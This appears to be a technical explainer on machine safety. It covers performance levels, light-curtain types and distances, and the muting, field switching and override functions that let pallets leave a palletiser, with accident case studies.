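# Muting, field switching and reduced-speed modes: certified ways to change a machine's protection by context, and what a learned trigger would change

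## How a machine's protective functions are specified and certified

A palletiser stacks boxes on pallets and sends the full pallets out on a conveyor through an opening in the fence around the machine. A person can walk in through the same opening, so a light curtain often guards it with a row of infrared beams that run from a sender on one side to a receiver on the other. When someone breaks a beam, the curtain switches off its outputs, a safety controller registers the change, and contactors (heavy-duty relays) cut the power to the drives. Detecting the person, deciding to stop and stopping together make up one safety function, which is a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury.

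A light curtain alone cannot distinguish a pallet from a person, so every departing pallet would stop the machine. *Safe material flow* (2023), a guide from the German sensor maker SICK, describes the usual remedy, in which extra sensors recognise the pallet and the control system ignores the curtain while the pallet passes. The laser scanner on a mobile robot monitors a longer stretch of floor as the robot speeds up, and a robot arm moves slowly while someone stands beside it to teach it a task. In each case, a signal or combination of signals, called the trigger, causes the control system to suspend, reshape or restore protection. Most triggers come from simple devices such as a light beam, a wheel encoder or a key switch. A model trained on data could in principle supply the trigger instead, and the effect would depend on what engineers already require of the protection itself.

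### From a risk to a required level

A machine builder begins with a risk assessment. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, gives the order of remedies. The builder designs the hazard away if possible, guards against what remains, and warns people about the rest. If the builder guards with a safety function, how reliable it must be depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long (more than once every fifteen minutes, for instance), and whether they could still get out of the way. The builder then uses a decision tree to find the required performance level from these answers.

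The performance level (PL) is a grade from a to e for how reliably a control system carries out a safety function. It is defined in ISO 13849-1, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization. The risk assessment, or a standard for that kind of machine, determines which safety functions a machine needs and at what level. The current edition of ISO 13849-1, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), does not specify these.

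The builder then writes the function down. DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview of the new edition from the German accident insurers' association, lists what the specification must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the required PL, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function must be active and the conditions for a restart. For the palletiser, it might read, "In automatic mode, when anything breaks a beam, the conveyor and the lifting gear stop within half a second, at PL d, and stay stopped until someone presses a reset button outside the fence." The specification covers operating modes because a function that is active in one mode may be off in another, and the builder has to decide this before designing any circuit.

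### What a performance level measures

Each PL corresponds to a band of PFH, a safety function's average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect, as when a contactor's contacts weld together and can no longer open. A failure that only stops the machine unnecessarily does not count. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a parallel grade, the safety integrity level (SIL), in its standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061. The bands below come from Hauke and colleagues. The third column converts them into dangerous failures per year in a fleet of 1,000 machines that run day and night.

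| PL | PFH, per hour | Dangerous failures a year in 1,000 machines | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 88 to 876 | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 26 to 88 | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 to 26 | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 to 9 | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 to 0.9 | 3 |

The PFH of the chain is the sum of its parts' PFH values. Suppose the palletiser's curtain contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the contactors 3 × 10⁻⁷. The sum is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, inside the band for PL d, and nearly all of it comes from the contactors. This sum is an estimate, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on one way to calculate PFH (ISO/TR 13849-3), cautions that different methods can yield different values.

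Better components lower the figure, but a better arrangement of them lowers it more. With two contactors in series, either one can cut the power, so one welded contactor does not disable the stop. But if one welds and nobody notices, the machine keeps running with only one working contactor. The control system therefore tests itself, for example by checking after each stop that both contactors have opened. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such tests find. According to DGUV, a single channel with added testing (Category 2 in ISO 13849-1) needs diagnostic coverage of at least 60% for each of its parts, and the most fault-tolerant arrangement (Category 4) needs 99%. A Category 2 system must also run its test at least 100 times as often as the safety function is needed, or run it when the function is needed and still prevent the harm.

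Two channels help only as long as they fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables both. Hauke and colleagues give contamination, overheating and short circuits as examples. To address this, ISO 13849-1 assigns a total of 100 points to eight typical counter-measures, most of them technical, and requires the design to score at least 65. This checklist of good design does not measure how often two channels fail together.

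Systematic faults are mistakes present from the design stage, such as an undersized part, a logic error or a software bug. Every copy of the machine has the same fault, which appears whenever the same conditions recur, so a failure rate per hour describes it poorly. The standard therefore regulates development through specifications, reviews, tests and documentation, with stricter demands at higher performance levels.

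### What a performance level leaves out

All these figures concern faults in the control system, not whether the sensor can detect a person. A light curtain with a resolution of 50 mm will let a finger through undetected every time, even in perfect working order, and its PFH will not change. A shiny panel beside a working curtain can also keep it from detecting a whole body, by reflecting light around the person so that the receiver still registers an unbroken beam.

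IEC 61496 sorts devices that detect people without a physical barrier, called electro-sensitive protective equipment (ESPE), into types. DGUV's *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015) explains that PL and SIL are not enough on their own, because the surroundings, the optics and the detection principle also limit how far a device can reduce risk. A Type 2 device may be used in safety functions up to PL c (SIL 1), a Type 3 device up to PL d (SIL 2) and a Type 4 device up to PL e (SIL 3). Type 1 is not in use. *Changes to IEC 61496 and EN 61496-1, and their consequences* (Stubenrauch and Sixt, 2014) gives safety laser scanners and safety cameras as typical Type 3 devices. According to Pilz's *EN/IEC 61496*, light curtains existed only as Type 2 and Type 4 until the 2020 edition of their part of the standard added another class.

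The types differ in how well a device must handle its own faults and how narrow its beams must be. According to Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, a guide from another sensor maker, a Type 2 device tests itself periodically and may lose its protective function between tests. A Type 3 device must keep protecting despite any single fault. A Type 4 device must lock out within its response time if a single fault stops it from detecting. At a distance of 3 m, a Type 2 curtain's beams may open by up to 5° to either side, and a Type 4 curtain's by only 2.5°. The beams can therefore spread sideways by about 26 cm for Type 2 and 13 cm for Type 4, so the shiny panel has to be farther from a Type 2 curtain's beams.

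A curtain's type limits the PL of any safety function that uses it. A Type 2 curtain cannot serve in a PL d function, even if its maker quotes a PFH far better than PL c requires, because the limit does not come from its electronics. Leuze gives a similar rule for the whole chain, stating that a safety function reaches no higher level than its weakest part.

The second edition of IEC 62046, *Safety of machinery* (July 2026), covers how to choose and install such devices. According to its introduction, a SIL or PL "is not sufficient as an indication of a device's suitability" as a safeguard. Suitability also depends on the means of sensing, on environmental conditions that affect detection and on behaviour under faults. The introduction adds that if a sensing technology has no product-specific safety standard, its suitability as the sole means of protection is unknown, and a builder should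 select such a device only after adequate research. This would apply even to a detector with an excellent PFH.

### How far away the curtain must stand

Even a suitable sensor protects nobody if the machine is still moving when the person arrives. The traditional formula for the distance between the curtain and the danger point is

S = K × T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped, and C is how far a body part can get past the curtain before the curtain responds.

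Take the palletiser with a curtain that detects objects of 30 mm and larger, enough for a hand. Suppose the curtain needs 0.02 s to respond, the controller and contactors 0.03 s and the machine 0.45 s to come to rest, so that T is 0.5 s. For curtains with a resolution d of up to 40 mm, Leuze gives C as 8 × (d − 14), here 8 × 16 = 128 mm. The calculation starts with K = 2,000 mm/s, the speed of a reaching arm:

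S = 2,000 × 0.5 + 128 = 1,128 mm

Because the result exceeds 500 mm, the builder may repeat the calculation with walking speed, 1,600 mm/s, provided that the distance does not drop below 500 mm:

S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm

The curtain must stand at least 93 cm from the nearest danger point. A coarser curtain that cannot reliably detect hands would need an allowance (C) of 85 cm for the reach of an arm, making the total distance 165 cm. Each tenth of a second cut from the stopping time allows the curtain to be 16 cm closer. The builder must also calculate the distance for someone reaching over the top and use the larger result.

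ISO 13855:2024, *Safety of machinery* (2024), is the current edition of the standard behind this formula. It replaced the 2010 edition and changed the notation. S is now called the "separation distance", and the intrusion distance C is now the reaching distance D_DS. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z, where Z covers factors such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that weaken with age. Any Z above zero would move the palletiser's curtain further out than 928 mm. If the hazard moves towards the person, a further term accounts for the distance it covers.

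The formula depends on assumptions about who approaches the machine and how. ISO limits the standard to people aged 14 and older and excludes running, jumping and falling. ISO describes the approach speeds as proven in practice, but someone who sprints at the opening can reach the machine before it stops, even if every component is certified and every distance is correct.

### What "certified" refers to

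In a sensor maker's brochure, "certified" normally means that an independent body has examined a component, such as a light curtain, against IEC 61496 and issued a certificate. The IEC does not assess conformity itself and leaves that to such bodies. The certificate covers the device when it is installed as the manual prescribes, but not the time the palletiser takes to stop. If a fitter mounts the curtain 60 cm from the rollers when the calculation calls for 93 cm, the certificate is still accurate, but a person could reach the rollers before they stop.

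Whether the protection works depends on the safety function, which the machine builder has to validate. Hauke and colleagues distinguish this validation from verification, in which the builder compares the performance level the design achieves with the one the risk assessment requires. Validation establishes, by analysis and by testing the actual machine, that the function meets everything in its specification. A test might involve breaking a light beam in each operating mode and timing the stop. The builder still has to do this work even if every part in the chain is certified. Leuze points out that the builder or the system integrator is also responsible for choosing the right type of device.

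The law applies to the machine as a whole. In the European Union, the manufacturer declares that the machine meets the essential safety requirements of the Machinery Directive, which the EU Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027. For most machines, no outside certifier takes part. Manufacturers rely on harmonised standards, whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal, because a machine that follows them has a "presumption of conformity". The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who departs from them must prove the machine is safe by other means, which Stubenrauch and Sixt describe as complex and costly for light curtains.

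The standards form a hierarchy. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100 on risk assessment, apply to all machinery. Type-B standards, such as ISO 13849-1 and ISO 13855, cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. Type-C standards cover a particular kind of machine and take precedence where they deviate from the general ones. EN 415-6, for example, covers pallet wrappers and includes an annex on muting. SICK notes that EN 415-6 dates from 2013 and so cannot cover later technology. It also notes that many installations now combine several machines, some with a type-C standard and some without, so no single document covers the whole installation. The builder then relies on the general standards and the risk assessment.

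### Suspending, reshaping and replacing protection

Context can change a machine's protection in three ways. The first is to suspend a safety function, as in muting, where the safety-related parts of the control system do so temporarily and automatically. The palletiser's curtain is muted under conditions meant to keep people from slipping in with the pallet. During muting, the curtain, or the muted part of it, does not stop the machine, so the trigger always reduces protection.

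A control system can also change a protective function without turning it off. A safety laser scanner has a protective field, the zone in which it must detect a person and trigger a stop, and the control system can switch between several predefined fields. IEC treats this automatic selection of detection zones as an optional function, separate from muting. A faulty signal can select a field that is too large, which stops the machine needlessly, or one that is too small, which leaves part of the danger zone unmonitored while the scanner reports no fault.

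Finally, one protective measure can replace another. Opening the gate of a robot cell normally stops the robot, which would make it impossible for a technician to go in and teach the arm. The technician therefore selects a mode that replaces the stop with a speed limit. DGUV explains that under the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, selecting a mode is itself a safety function whenever it turns other safety functions on or off. The selector then needs its own required PL.

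How reliable a trigger must be depends on whether anything else checks it. A light curtain with blanking ignores certain beams because a fixed object, such as a support table, blocks them. With reduced resolution, it ignores small objects, such as boards, that come and go anywhere in the field. Leuze allows an ordinary, non-safe control signal to switch blanking on and off during operation, but requires a safe signal for reduced resolution, for instance over two channels with opposite states. Blanking can use an ordinary signal because the curtain checks that the object is in place and stops the machine if the beams are clear, which reveals a false command at once. Under reduced resolution, an empty field is normal, so the curtain can't detect a false command this way. The machine would keep running behind a coarser curtain, and only the reliability of the signal would protect a hand from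 the rollers.

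## Muting a light curtain to let a pallet through

SICK's guide to material flow quotes ISO 13849-1, which defines muting as the "temporary automatic suspension" of a safety function. At the palletiser, this means that muting starts without an operator pressing a button, and the curtain protects again as soon as the load has gone. The safety-related parts of the control system do the muting, so the ordinary controller that runs the conveyor cannot switch the curtain off on its own. SICK's *deTec4 Safety light curtain* (2026), the manual for a curtain with built-in muting, adds that muting may be active only while the load blocks the way into the hazardous area.

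The control system therefore has to distinguish a load from a person, normally with two or four sensors. Most are photoelectric sensors, which send out a single beam and detect whether something is blocking it. They can show only that something long enough crossed the beams in the right order and at about the right speed, not that it was a pallet. While the curtain is off, the load keeps people out by filling the opening.

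### One pallet, signal by signal

In this example, the conveyor carries loads 1.2 m long out through the curtain at 0.2 m/s. Sensors A1 and A2 are inside the fence, 45 cm and 15 cm before the curtain. B1 and B2 are outside, 15 cm and 45 cm beyond it. The table shows one load's passage, starting when its front edge reaches A1. The logic comes from Siemens' *Sequential Muting of a Light Curtain with S7-1500* (2021), a worked example for a safety controller.

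| Time | Position of the load | Sensors blocked | Curtain | Muting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Front reaches A1 | A1 | clear | off |
| 1.5 s | Front reaches A2 | A1, A2 | clear | starts |
| 2.25 s | Front enters the curtain | A1, A2 | broken | on |
| 3 s | Front reaches B1 | A1, A2, B1 | broken | on |
| 4.5 s | Front reaches B2 | all four | broken | on |
| 6 s | Rear clears A1 | A2, B1, B2 | broken | on |
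| 7.5 s | Rear clears A2 | B1, B2 | broken | on |
| 8.25 s | Rear leaves the curtain | B1, B2 | clear | on |
| 9 s | Rear clears B1 | B2 | clear | ends |
| 10.5 s | Rear clears B2 | none | clear | off |

Muting lasts 7.5 s, and the load is in the curtain for 6 s of that. The program tracks the load's passage as a series of states, one for each signal change. If a sensor switches out of order, the controller stops both the conveyor and the machine. The load must also block all four sensors at once, so it must be at least as long as the distance from A1 to B2, here 90 cm.

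This minimum length is the main safeguard against someone entering on foot. A person walking in from outside might block B2 with one leg and B1 with the other mid-stride, and muting would start. But B2 would clear as soon as the back leg moved on, before anything had reached A1, and the machine would stop.

Siemens also sets a discrepancy time for each pair, the longest its two sensors may be in different states. The load takes 1.5 s to get from A1 to A2, so a limit of 2 s would suit this conveyor. The limit detects stuck sensors and jammed loads, but it would not detect a person, who walks the 30 cm between the two beams in about 0.2 s.

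### Choosing the distances

For this layout, the deTec4 manual gives these conditions:

L1 ≥ v × 2 × 0.100 s, and L1 < 0.4 m

L2 − L1 > 0.5 m

L2 < L3

where v is the speed of the load, L1 is the distance between the inner sensors (A2 and B1), L2 is the distance between the outer sensors (A1 and B2), and L3 is the length of the load. The sensors must be symmetrical about the curtain. In the example, L1 is 0.3 m, L2 is 0.9 m and L3 is 1.2 m, so all the conditions hold.

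The lower limit on L1 gives the electronics time to activate muting before the load reaches the curtain. At 0.2 m/s, the limit is only 4 cm. If the inner sensors were closer than that, the load could break the curtain before muting began and stop the machine unnecessarily, but nobody would be in danger.

The upper limit leaves people little room to step through the curtain while it is muted. Muting starts shortly before the load enters the curtain and ends shortly after it leaves, so the curtain is briefly muted while the opening is clear. Each inner sensor is less than 20 cm from the curtain, which keeps the load within that distance during those moments. The limit on L2 − L1 keeps the two sensors of a pair at least 25 cm apart, too far for one leg to block both.

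A faster conveyor narrows the range of allowed spacings. At 1 m/s, L1 must be at least 20 cm. At 2 m/s, the lower and upper limits meet, and no spacing satisfies both.

Gaps between boxes complicate this, because a beam that shines through a gap looks like the end of the load. To prevent false stops, SICK lets the builder set how long the system ignores a cleared sensor. The preset for the simpler layouts is half a second, which covers a 10 cm gap at 0.2 m/s. But this also keeps muting on for half a second after the real end of the load has passed the sensor, so the rear edge is 25 cm beyond the curtain when muting ends, instead of 15 cm. At 1 m/s, the same setting would put it 65 cm beyond, enough for a person to walk through undetected behind the load.

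### The conditions and the reasons for them

IEC 62046 requires at least two independent signals to start muting. Otherwise, a single stuck sensor or short circuit could turn off the curtain for anyone who walked up. SICK also requires separate wiring for the two signals and does not let muting depend entirely on software signals, such as those from the conveyor's controller, because a single programming error there could set both signals at once.

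The signals must follow the right sequence, the right timing or both. If two sensors switch at the same moment, the cause may be a short circuit between their wires. When both sensors connect directly to the deTec4 receiver, the curtain switches off its outputs if their signals arrive simultaneously. The fitter must therefore offset the sensors so that their signals arrive at least 50 ms apart, which takes an offset of at least 1 cm for a pallet moving at 0.2 m/s.

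Muting must end when any signal that maintains it drops out. ABB's manual for a muting program block reproduces the related rules from the 2012 edition of IEC 61496-1. Under these rules, muting may end when the curtain becomes clear, but something else must also be able to end it. Otherwise, someone following close behind the load could keep the curtain muted by continuing to break the beams. Muting also must not start when the curtain has already switched off its outputs. Without that rule, a person might walk in and stop the machine, and the next load could then cancel the stop.

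Sensors also get stuck, misaligned or taped over. In a two-sensor layout, SICK requires both signals to be off at the same time before each new cycle. If someone tapes over one sensor, blocking the other can start muting only once until the tape comes off. The time allowed between the two signals determines how long after the taping this can happen. ABB's block allows at most 4 s and then reports a fault. SICK's preset is 24 hours, so a person could tape over one sensor in the morning and start muting by blocking the other that evening. The builder can shorten this time in the configuration software.

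While the curtain is muted, something else has to provide safe conditions. The load on a pallet does this by blocking the opening. An empty pallet blocks almost none of it, so SICK wants the sensors to detect the material and not the pallet or vehicle that carries it. Once the load has passed, the control system must restore every safety function it suspended.

### Crossed beams and exit-only sensors

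IEC 62046 calls the four-sensor arrangement the T configuration. It also describes an X configuration with two crossed beams and, for loads that only leave, an L configuration with two parallel beams.

In the X configuration, two beams run diagonally across the conveyor and cross at or near the curtain. Muting is active while the load blocks both beams. This uses two fewer sensors and still works in both directions, but the sensors are harder to position. Siemens also notes that the load needs a minimum width as well as a minimum length.

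One person standing at the crossing point breaks both beams. If that point were outside the fence, the person would mute the curtain and could then walk in. If it is inside, the person has to go through the curtain to reach it, which stops the machine. SICK puts the crossing point on the line of the curtain or, where that is impossible, on the hazardous side. Siemens recommends the hazardous side as the first choice, as close to the curtain as possible. If the point were deep inside, an entering load would keep both beams blocked well after its rear had cleared the curtain, and someone could follow it in.

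The height of the beams matters for a similar reason. Near the floor, one shoe at the crossing point could block both beams. A standard European pallet is about 14 cm high, so beams at 10 cm would also respond to an empty pallet. The 2026 edition of IEC 62046 gives guidance on the mounting height of the sensors and the height of the crossing point.

The L configuration would suit the palletiser, whose loads only come out. Both sensors are inside the fence, where nobody can reach them from outside without first breaking the curtain. The drawback is that the rear of the load clears both sensors before it clears the curtain, so a timer has to keep muting active for the rest of the passage.

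With A1 and A2 in the same places as before, the load's rear edge clears A1 when it is 45 cm from the curtain. SICK's condition for the timer is v × t > L2, where L2 is now the distance from the curtain to A1, so t must exceed 0.45 m / 0.2 m/s = 2.25 s. The preset time is 4 s, which starts after the half second allowed for gaps. In those 4.5 s the load travels 90 cm, so its rear edge is 45 cm beyond the curtain when muting ends, and a person could fit into the space behind it.

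SICK therefore recommends adding a function that ends muting once the curtain is clear. With the preset delays of 0.5 s for gaps and 0.2 s for the end of muting, the pallet's rear edge is only 14 cm from the curtain when muting ends. The timer remains as a backup in case the curtain does not clear.

### The space beside the load

According to SICK's guide, the central requirement for any muting arrangement is that nobody can get through to the hazard while muting is active, whether by walking beside or behind the load or by riding on it. If the opening is much wider than the pallet, a person can walk in alongside it even when all the signals are correct.

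Making the gap as narrow as possible creates another hazard, because a moving load can crush someone against the edge of the fence. IEC 62046 therefore gives guidance on both minimum and maximum distances between the load and the fixed parts around it.

Where no fixed gap satisfies both, the builder can protect the space with swing doors on either side of the load or an additional vertical light curtain beside it. The 2026 edition includes examples of each. SICK's electronics for four-sensor muting can take signals from up to three more safety sensors, such as switches on the doors.

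Loads of varying width make this harder. A fence opening that suits a pallet 1.2 m wide leaves 40 cm more space when the next pallet is 80 cm wide. The muting sensors may not detect the difference, because the two loads can be identical along the direction of travel. A pair of sensors facing each other across the conveyor can also check the width, but SICK specifies that all objects must then be the same width as they pass.

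### Time limits and a stopped conveyor

The expected muting time in the four-sensor layout is the length of the load plus L1, divided by the speed:

(1.2 + 0.3) / 0.2 = 7.5 s

A limit of about 10 s would allow for some slow running. If muting is still active when the limit expires, the control system ends it. The machine then stops if the curtain is blocked at that moment.

Manufacturers allow far longer times than this. ABB's block accepts a limit of up to 120 minutes. In the simpler deTec4 layouts the preset is 24 hours, more than 11,000 times what the example needs. A limit that long gives little protection if someone holds a sensor blocked. The software also lets the builder switch the limit off. SICK warns that the system then cannot detect external errors, so the builder must assess the risk and choose other measures, such as ending muting when the curtain clears.

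One reason for long limits is that a load may wait in the opening for several minutes when the next conveyor is full. A 10 s limit would turn each wait into a fault. The builder can keep the short limit if a signal reports whether the belt is running. SICK's belt-stop function pauses the timers while the belt is stationary. During that time it also monitors the muting sensors and the curtain, and ends muting if any of their signals change, because they should stay constant while nothing is moving. When a muting time limit is set, muting can last no longer than 24 hours in total, even with the timers paused.

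The belt signal is a context signal that can prolong muting. If it wrongly indicated that the belt had stopped, the timers would stop, but the moving load would soon change a sensor's state, which would end muting. IEC 62046 now includes a similar example, in which a conveyor signal controls the muting time limit.

### Muting enable and partial muting

The machine's ordinary controller usually has data on when a pallet is due. Many muting systems use this data to set an additional signal, the muting enable, without which muting cannot start. ABB recommends it as a precaution against manipulation. If someone triggers the sensors when no pallet is due, ABB's function block reports a fault and switches off its output. Siemens' program instead ignores the sensors while the enable signal is off, so the curtain stays active.

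SICK requires the enable signal to change from off to on for every load and still be on when the relevant muting sensor switches. An output stuck on or a wire bridge therefore cannot leave muting permanently enabled.

The enable signal can come from an ordinary controller or sensor because it only adds a condition. If it fails to appear, the load interrupts an active curtain and the machine stops. If it appears wrongly, two muting sensors still have to report a load in the right way. But SICK states that the safety of muting must not depend on the enable signal alone.

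Partial muting mutes only some of the curtain's beams. In SICK's preset, only the top beam stays active, and anything that breaks it stops the machine. This works if every load is lower than that beam, and it helps guard against people riding in on a pallet. The builder can also use the configuration software to choose which individual beams stay active.

For loads of different heights, another signal can switch from partial to full muting before a tall load arrives. If this signal is missing, muting stays partial and a tall load stops the machine. If it comes at the wrong time, the beams above a low load are muted too, leaving the space over the load unprotected while it passes. This signal can therefore reduce protection in a way that the enable signal cannot, even though the ordinary controller may supply both.

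### Clearing a jam by hand

When a box slips and blocks the wrong sensor, muting ends with the load still in the curtain. The machine stops and cannot restart while the load is blocking the curtain. Somebody has to move the load, and running the conveyor is usually the quickest way.

An override lets an operator suspend the curtain by hand, and the operator must then watch for people until the override ends. On the deTec4, the override is available only after an error, and only if at least one muting sensor is active and something is breaking the curtain. The switch must be outside the hazardous area, out of reach of anyone inside, and where the operator can see the whole area.

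SICK limits the duration of an override to the total muting time, which is 24 hours in the simpler layouts unless the builder shortens it. The system also allows only five overrides in a row, the preset number, and locks out on the sixth. The lockout makes it harder for staff to run a line all day with a misaligned sensor by pressing the override for each pallet. An error-free muting cycle, a reset of the muting function or a restart of the system clears the override counter. An override can bypass the beams that partial muting would leave active.

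Siemens restricts its override more than SICK does. The operator presses the acknowledgement button twice within four seconds and holds it down. Only the conveyor can then run, and it stops when the operator lets go, when all the muting sensors are clear or when the maximum muting time expires. SICK's override turns the curtain's outputs back on, so everything that depends on them may start, including the palletiser if the builder has not separated its circuit from the conveyor's.

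### The dispute over muting lamps

Many muted openings have a lamp that lights while the curtain is off. ABB says indicator lights must show when muting is active, and the rules it quotes from IEC 61496-1 call for "a mute status signal or indicator". Siemens's controller monitors the lamp's circuit and, if it detects a broken wire, ends muting and stops the conveyor and the machine.

According to SICK's guide, not every muting system needs a lamp, though it is commonly believed that they all do. Some type-C standards prescribe one, but ISO 13849-1 calls for an indication only "in some applications". Under IEC 62046, builders should consider whether an indicator might encourage people to try to enter the hazardous zone, and SICK concludes that it may be better to have none.

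Both positions are reasonable. A lamp warns staff that the curtain will not protect them at that moment, and a lamp that stays lit shows maintenance staff that muting has got stuck. But it also shows anyone who wants to get in when to go. A status signal to the control system could be a compromise, since it would satisfy the wording of IEC 61496-1 without a light at the opening. If a type-C standard for the machine requires a lamp, a manufacturer that relies on that standard has to fit one.

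### What changed in IEC 62046 in 2026

The IEC published the second edition of IEC 62046 on 28 July 2026, replacing the 2018 edition. The main changes listed in the foreword include updated muting requirements, a new structure, more information on vision and radar systems, fuller treatment of whole-body access, and alignment with the new ISO 13855.

The muting requirements have moved from clause 5.7 to clause 6.2.5, and the sensor layouts from Annex D to Annex E, so clause and annex numbers cited in older manuals and type-C standards no longer match. In IEC's 2018 edition, the annex's title referred to photoelectric muting sensors "when used to allow access by materials". The title now refers to muting "where whole body access is possible", which puts the emphasis on the person who might get through.

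The list of optional functions now includes automatic selection of detection zones, which changes the active zone "while still providing protection", according to an IEC draft from December 2024. Two examples in the new edition use it to let material into or out of a hazard zone, one with a light curtain and the other with an upright laser scanner. The standard therefore now covers both muting and zone selection as ways to let a pallet through.

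The new edition also has an informative annex, Annex H, on estimating the PL or SIL of muting systems. It treats the muting sensors as a subsystem of their own, with separate block diagrams for two and four sensors, and covers preconditions, diagnostics and common-cause failures. It includes example calculations for both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. This gives builders a common method for working out what PL a few inexpensive sensors can support, which they would otherwise have to decide case by case.

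### How ordinary sensors can support a high performance level

A false muting signal disables the stop, so the muting sensors count towards the stop's PL. But they are often ordinary industrial parts. ABB accepts pushbuttons, limit switches and proximity switches that are not fail-safe. In Schneider Electric's *Details of the application example*, the light grid connects to the safety controller over two channels, but each muting sensor has only one.

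Rockwell Automation's 2016 application guide *Safety Function* uses two ordinary photoelectric sensors in a muting application rated Category 4, PL e. Its risk assessment required only Category 3, PL d. Hauke and colleagues also give a worked example of a muting circuit, at Category 3, PL d.

The high rating comes from how the sensors are arranged. Two sensors form two channels, because muting needs both. Each passing load tests them, because a working sensor must switch on and off once per load, at the right point in the sequence. If a sensor sticks in either state, it breaks the sequence and the controller stops the machine. Rockwell's block checks the time from one sensor to the other, the time from the second sensor to the curtain, and the total muting time.

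As a rough estimate, suppose a sensor falsely reports a load once in 100 years of operation (876,000 hours) on average. That rate, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, is in the band for PL c. If a load passes every two minutes and exposes any stuck sensor, both sensors can be stuck at once only if the second fails within the same two minutes. That would happen about 10⁻¹³ times per hour, which is low enough to ignore.

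The two sensors could still fail together from a common cause. If 2% of the sensor failures affected both at once, the frequency would be 0.02 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the band for PL e. Nearly all the remaining risk would then come from shared causes such as a knocked bracket, dirt on both lenses or a fault in a common power supply. Mounting the sensors separately and giving them separate power supplies would improve the result more than using better sensors.

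The calculation also holds only if loads pass often. On a line that sends out one pallet a day, a stuck sensor could go unnoticed for 24 hours unless the controller limits how long two sensors may disagree. During that time, anything that blocked the other sensor might mute the curtain. With ABB's limit of 4 s, the controller would detect the fault almost at once, however rarely pallets pass.

The sensors' wiring affects how many faults the sequence check has to detect. In Siemens' example, a sensor sends a signal when something blocks its beam, so a broken wire looks like a clear beam and muting cannot start. In Rockwell Automation's example, a sensor sends a signal when its beam is clear, so a broken wire looks like a load, and the machine is safe only because the false load does not fit the expected sequence.

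Rockwell's muting logic is a pre-certified program block, but such a certificate covers only part of the function. PLCnext's *Details of the application example*, a help page for another safety controller, states that a function block alone is not enough to reach the PL required by the risk analysis. The builder must also choose suitable wiring and settings and design out any faults the system cannot detect.

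The PL also rests on the assumption that signals matching a load come from a load. Siemens warns that the builder must ensure a person cannot produce the same sequence. Suppose a worker pushes a loaded trolley, 1.2 m long, in through the palletiser's opening at the speed of the conveyor. If the layout permits travel in both directions, the trolley passes every check in the table. The worker walking close behind it blocks the beams as the last part of a load would, so muting continues until both are inside. Every sensor has worked correctly, so diagnostics show no fault and the PFH is unchanged. Because the palletiser's loads only come out, the builder can prevent this by turning on SICK's direction detection, which accepts loads only if they reach the A sensors first.

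## How muting is defeated, and certified alternatives to it

Defeat is a deliberate action that makes a protective device ineffective, such as taping over a muting sensor to turn off the light curtain. A worker who follows a trolley into the palletiser may have no such intent and just be taking the shortest way in. In both cases, the control system treats signals caused by a person as those of a load.

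### Accidents at palletisers

The best-documented death behind a light curtain that had been switched off happened at an ice cream factory in Massachusetts. NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, describes it in *Worker Killed when Caught Inside a Palletizer Hoist Area* (2007). The light curtain guarded the opening where full pallets left the machine. The control system switched it off when a full pallet was ready to leave, and on again once an electric eye had detected the next empty pallet in position on the hoist. The electric eye sometimes missed broken or crooked pallets. The hoist then stayed down, the curtain stayed off, and operators routinely walked in through the opening to straighten the pallet.

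At about 1:30 in the morning on 16 March 2004, a 45-year-old operator working overtime apparently did this, though nobody saw the accident. The eye detected the pallet, and the hoist rose with him on it and crushed him against the plate above. The same signal switched the curtain back on, but he had already passed it, and it could detect only someone crossing the opening. The curtain had also been off while no load blocked the opening to keep people out.

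In other accidents, too, a worker clearing a fault set off the signal that started the machine. OSHA's *Employee killed when caught in palletizer*, a US government summary of a 1990 case, describes a forklift driver who reached in to pull an empty pallet into place. He tripped the electric eye that controlled the elevator, which rose and pinned him against the frame. *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly*, OSHA's summary of a 1987 case, describes a worker who moved a bag that had apparently been blocking a light-beam safety device, and the palletiser started up. A restart interlock, which keeps a machine stopped until someone presses a reset button, is meant to prevent such a restart. *Une étude des accidents en automatisme* (Dei Svaldi and Charpentier, 2004) describes a French worker who was freeing a rag from a turntable's chain when his arm passed through the beam that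 triggers the outfeed, and the chain pulled in his fingers.

Published cases of people entering a machine through a muted light curtain are hard to find, and none of these three is one. The trade site HSE Network (2026) reports that a Scottish fish processor was fined £451,500 after a palletiser severely injured a supervisor, who had entered by removing a loose panel. In CDC's *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* (1996), the worker got in past removable safety chains. *Eingeklemmt in Laserschweißanlage*, from the German accident insurer BG ETEM, describes a disabled light curtain, but somebody had switched it off by selecting set-up mode.

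The lack of cases is weak evidence that muting is safe, because accident statistics do not usually list muting separately. *Passage des charges palettisées*, a 2008 guide from INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, counts 21 fatal and 35 serious accidents at palletisers, pallet wrappers and similar machines between 1984 and 2005. Half happened while people were dealing with disruptions to production and a third during maintenance. The guide does not give the number of victims who entered through a muted opening. Its figures come from a French database that does not include every accident.

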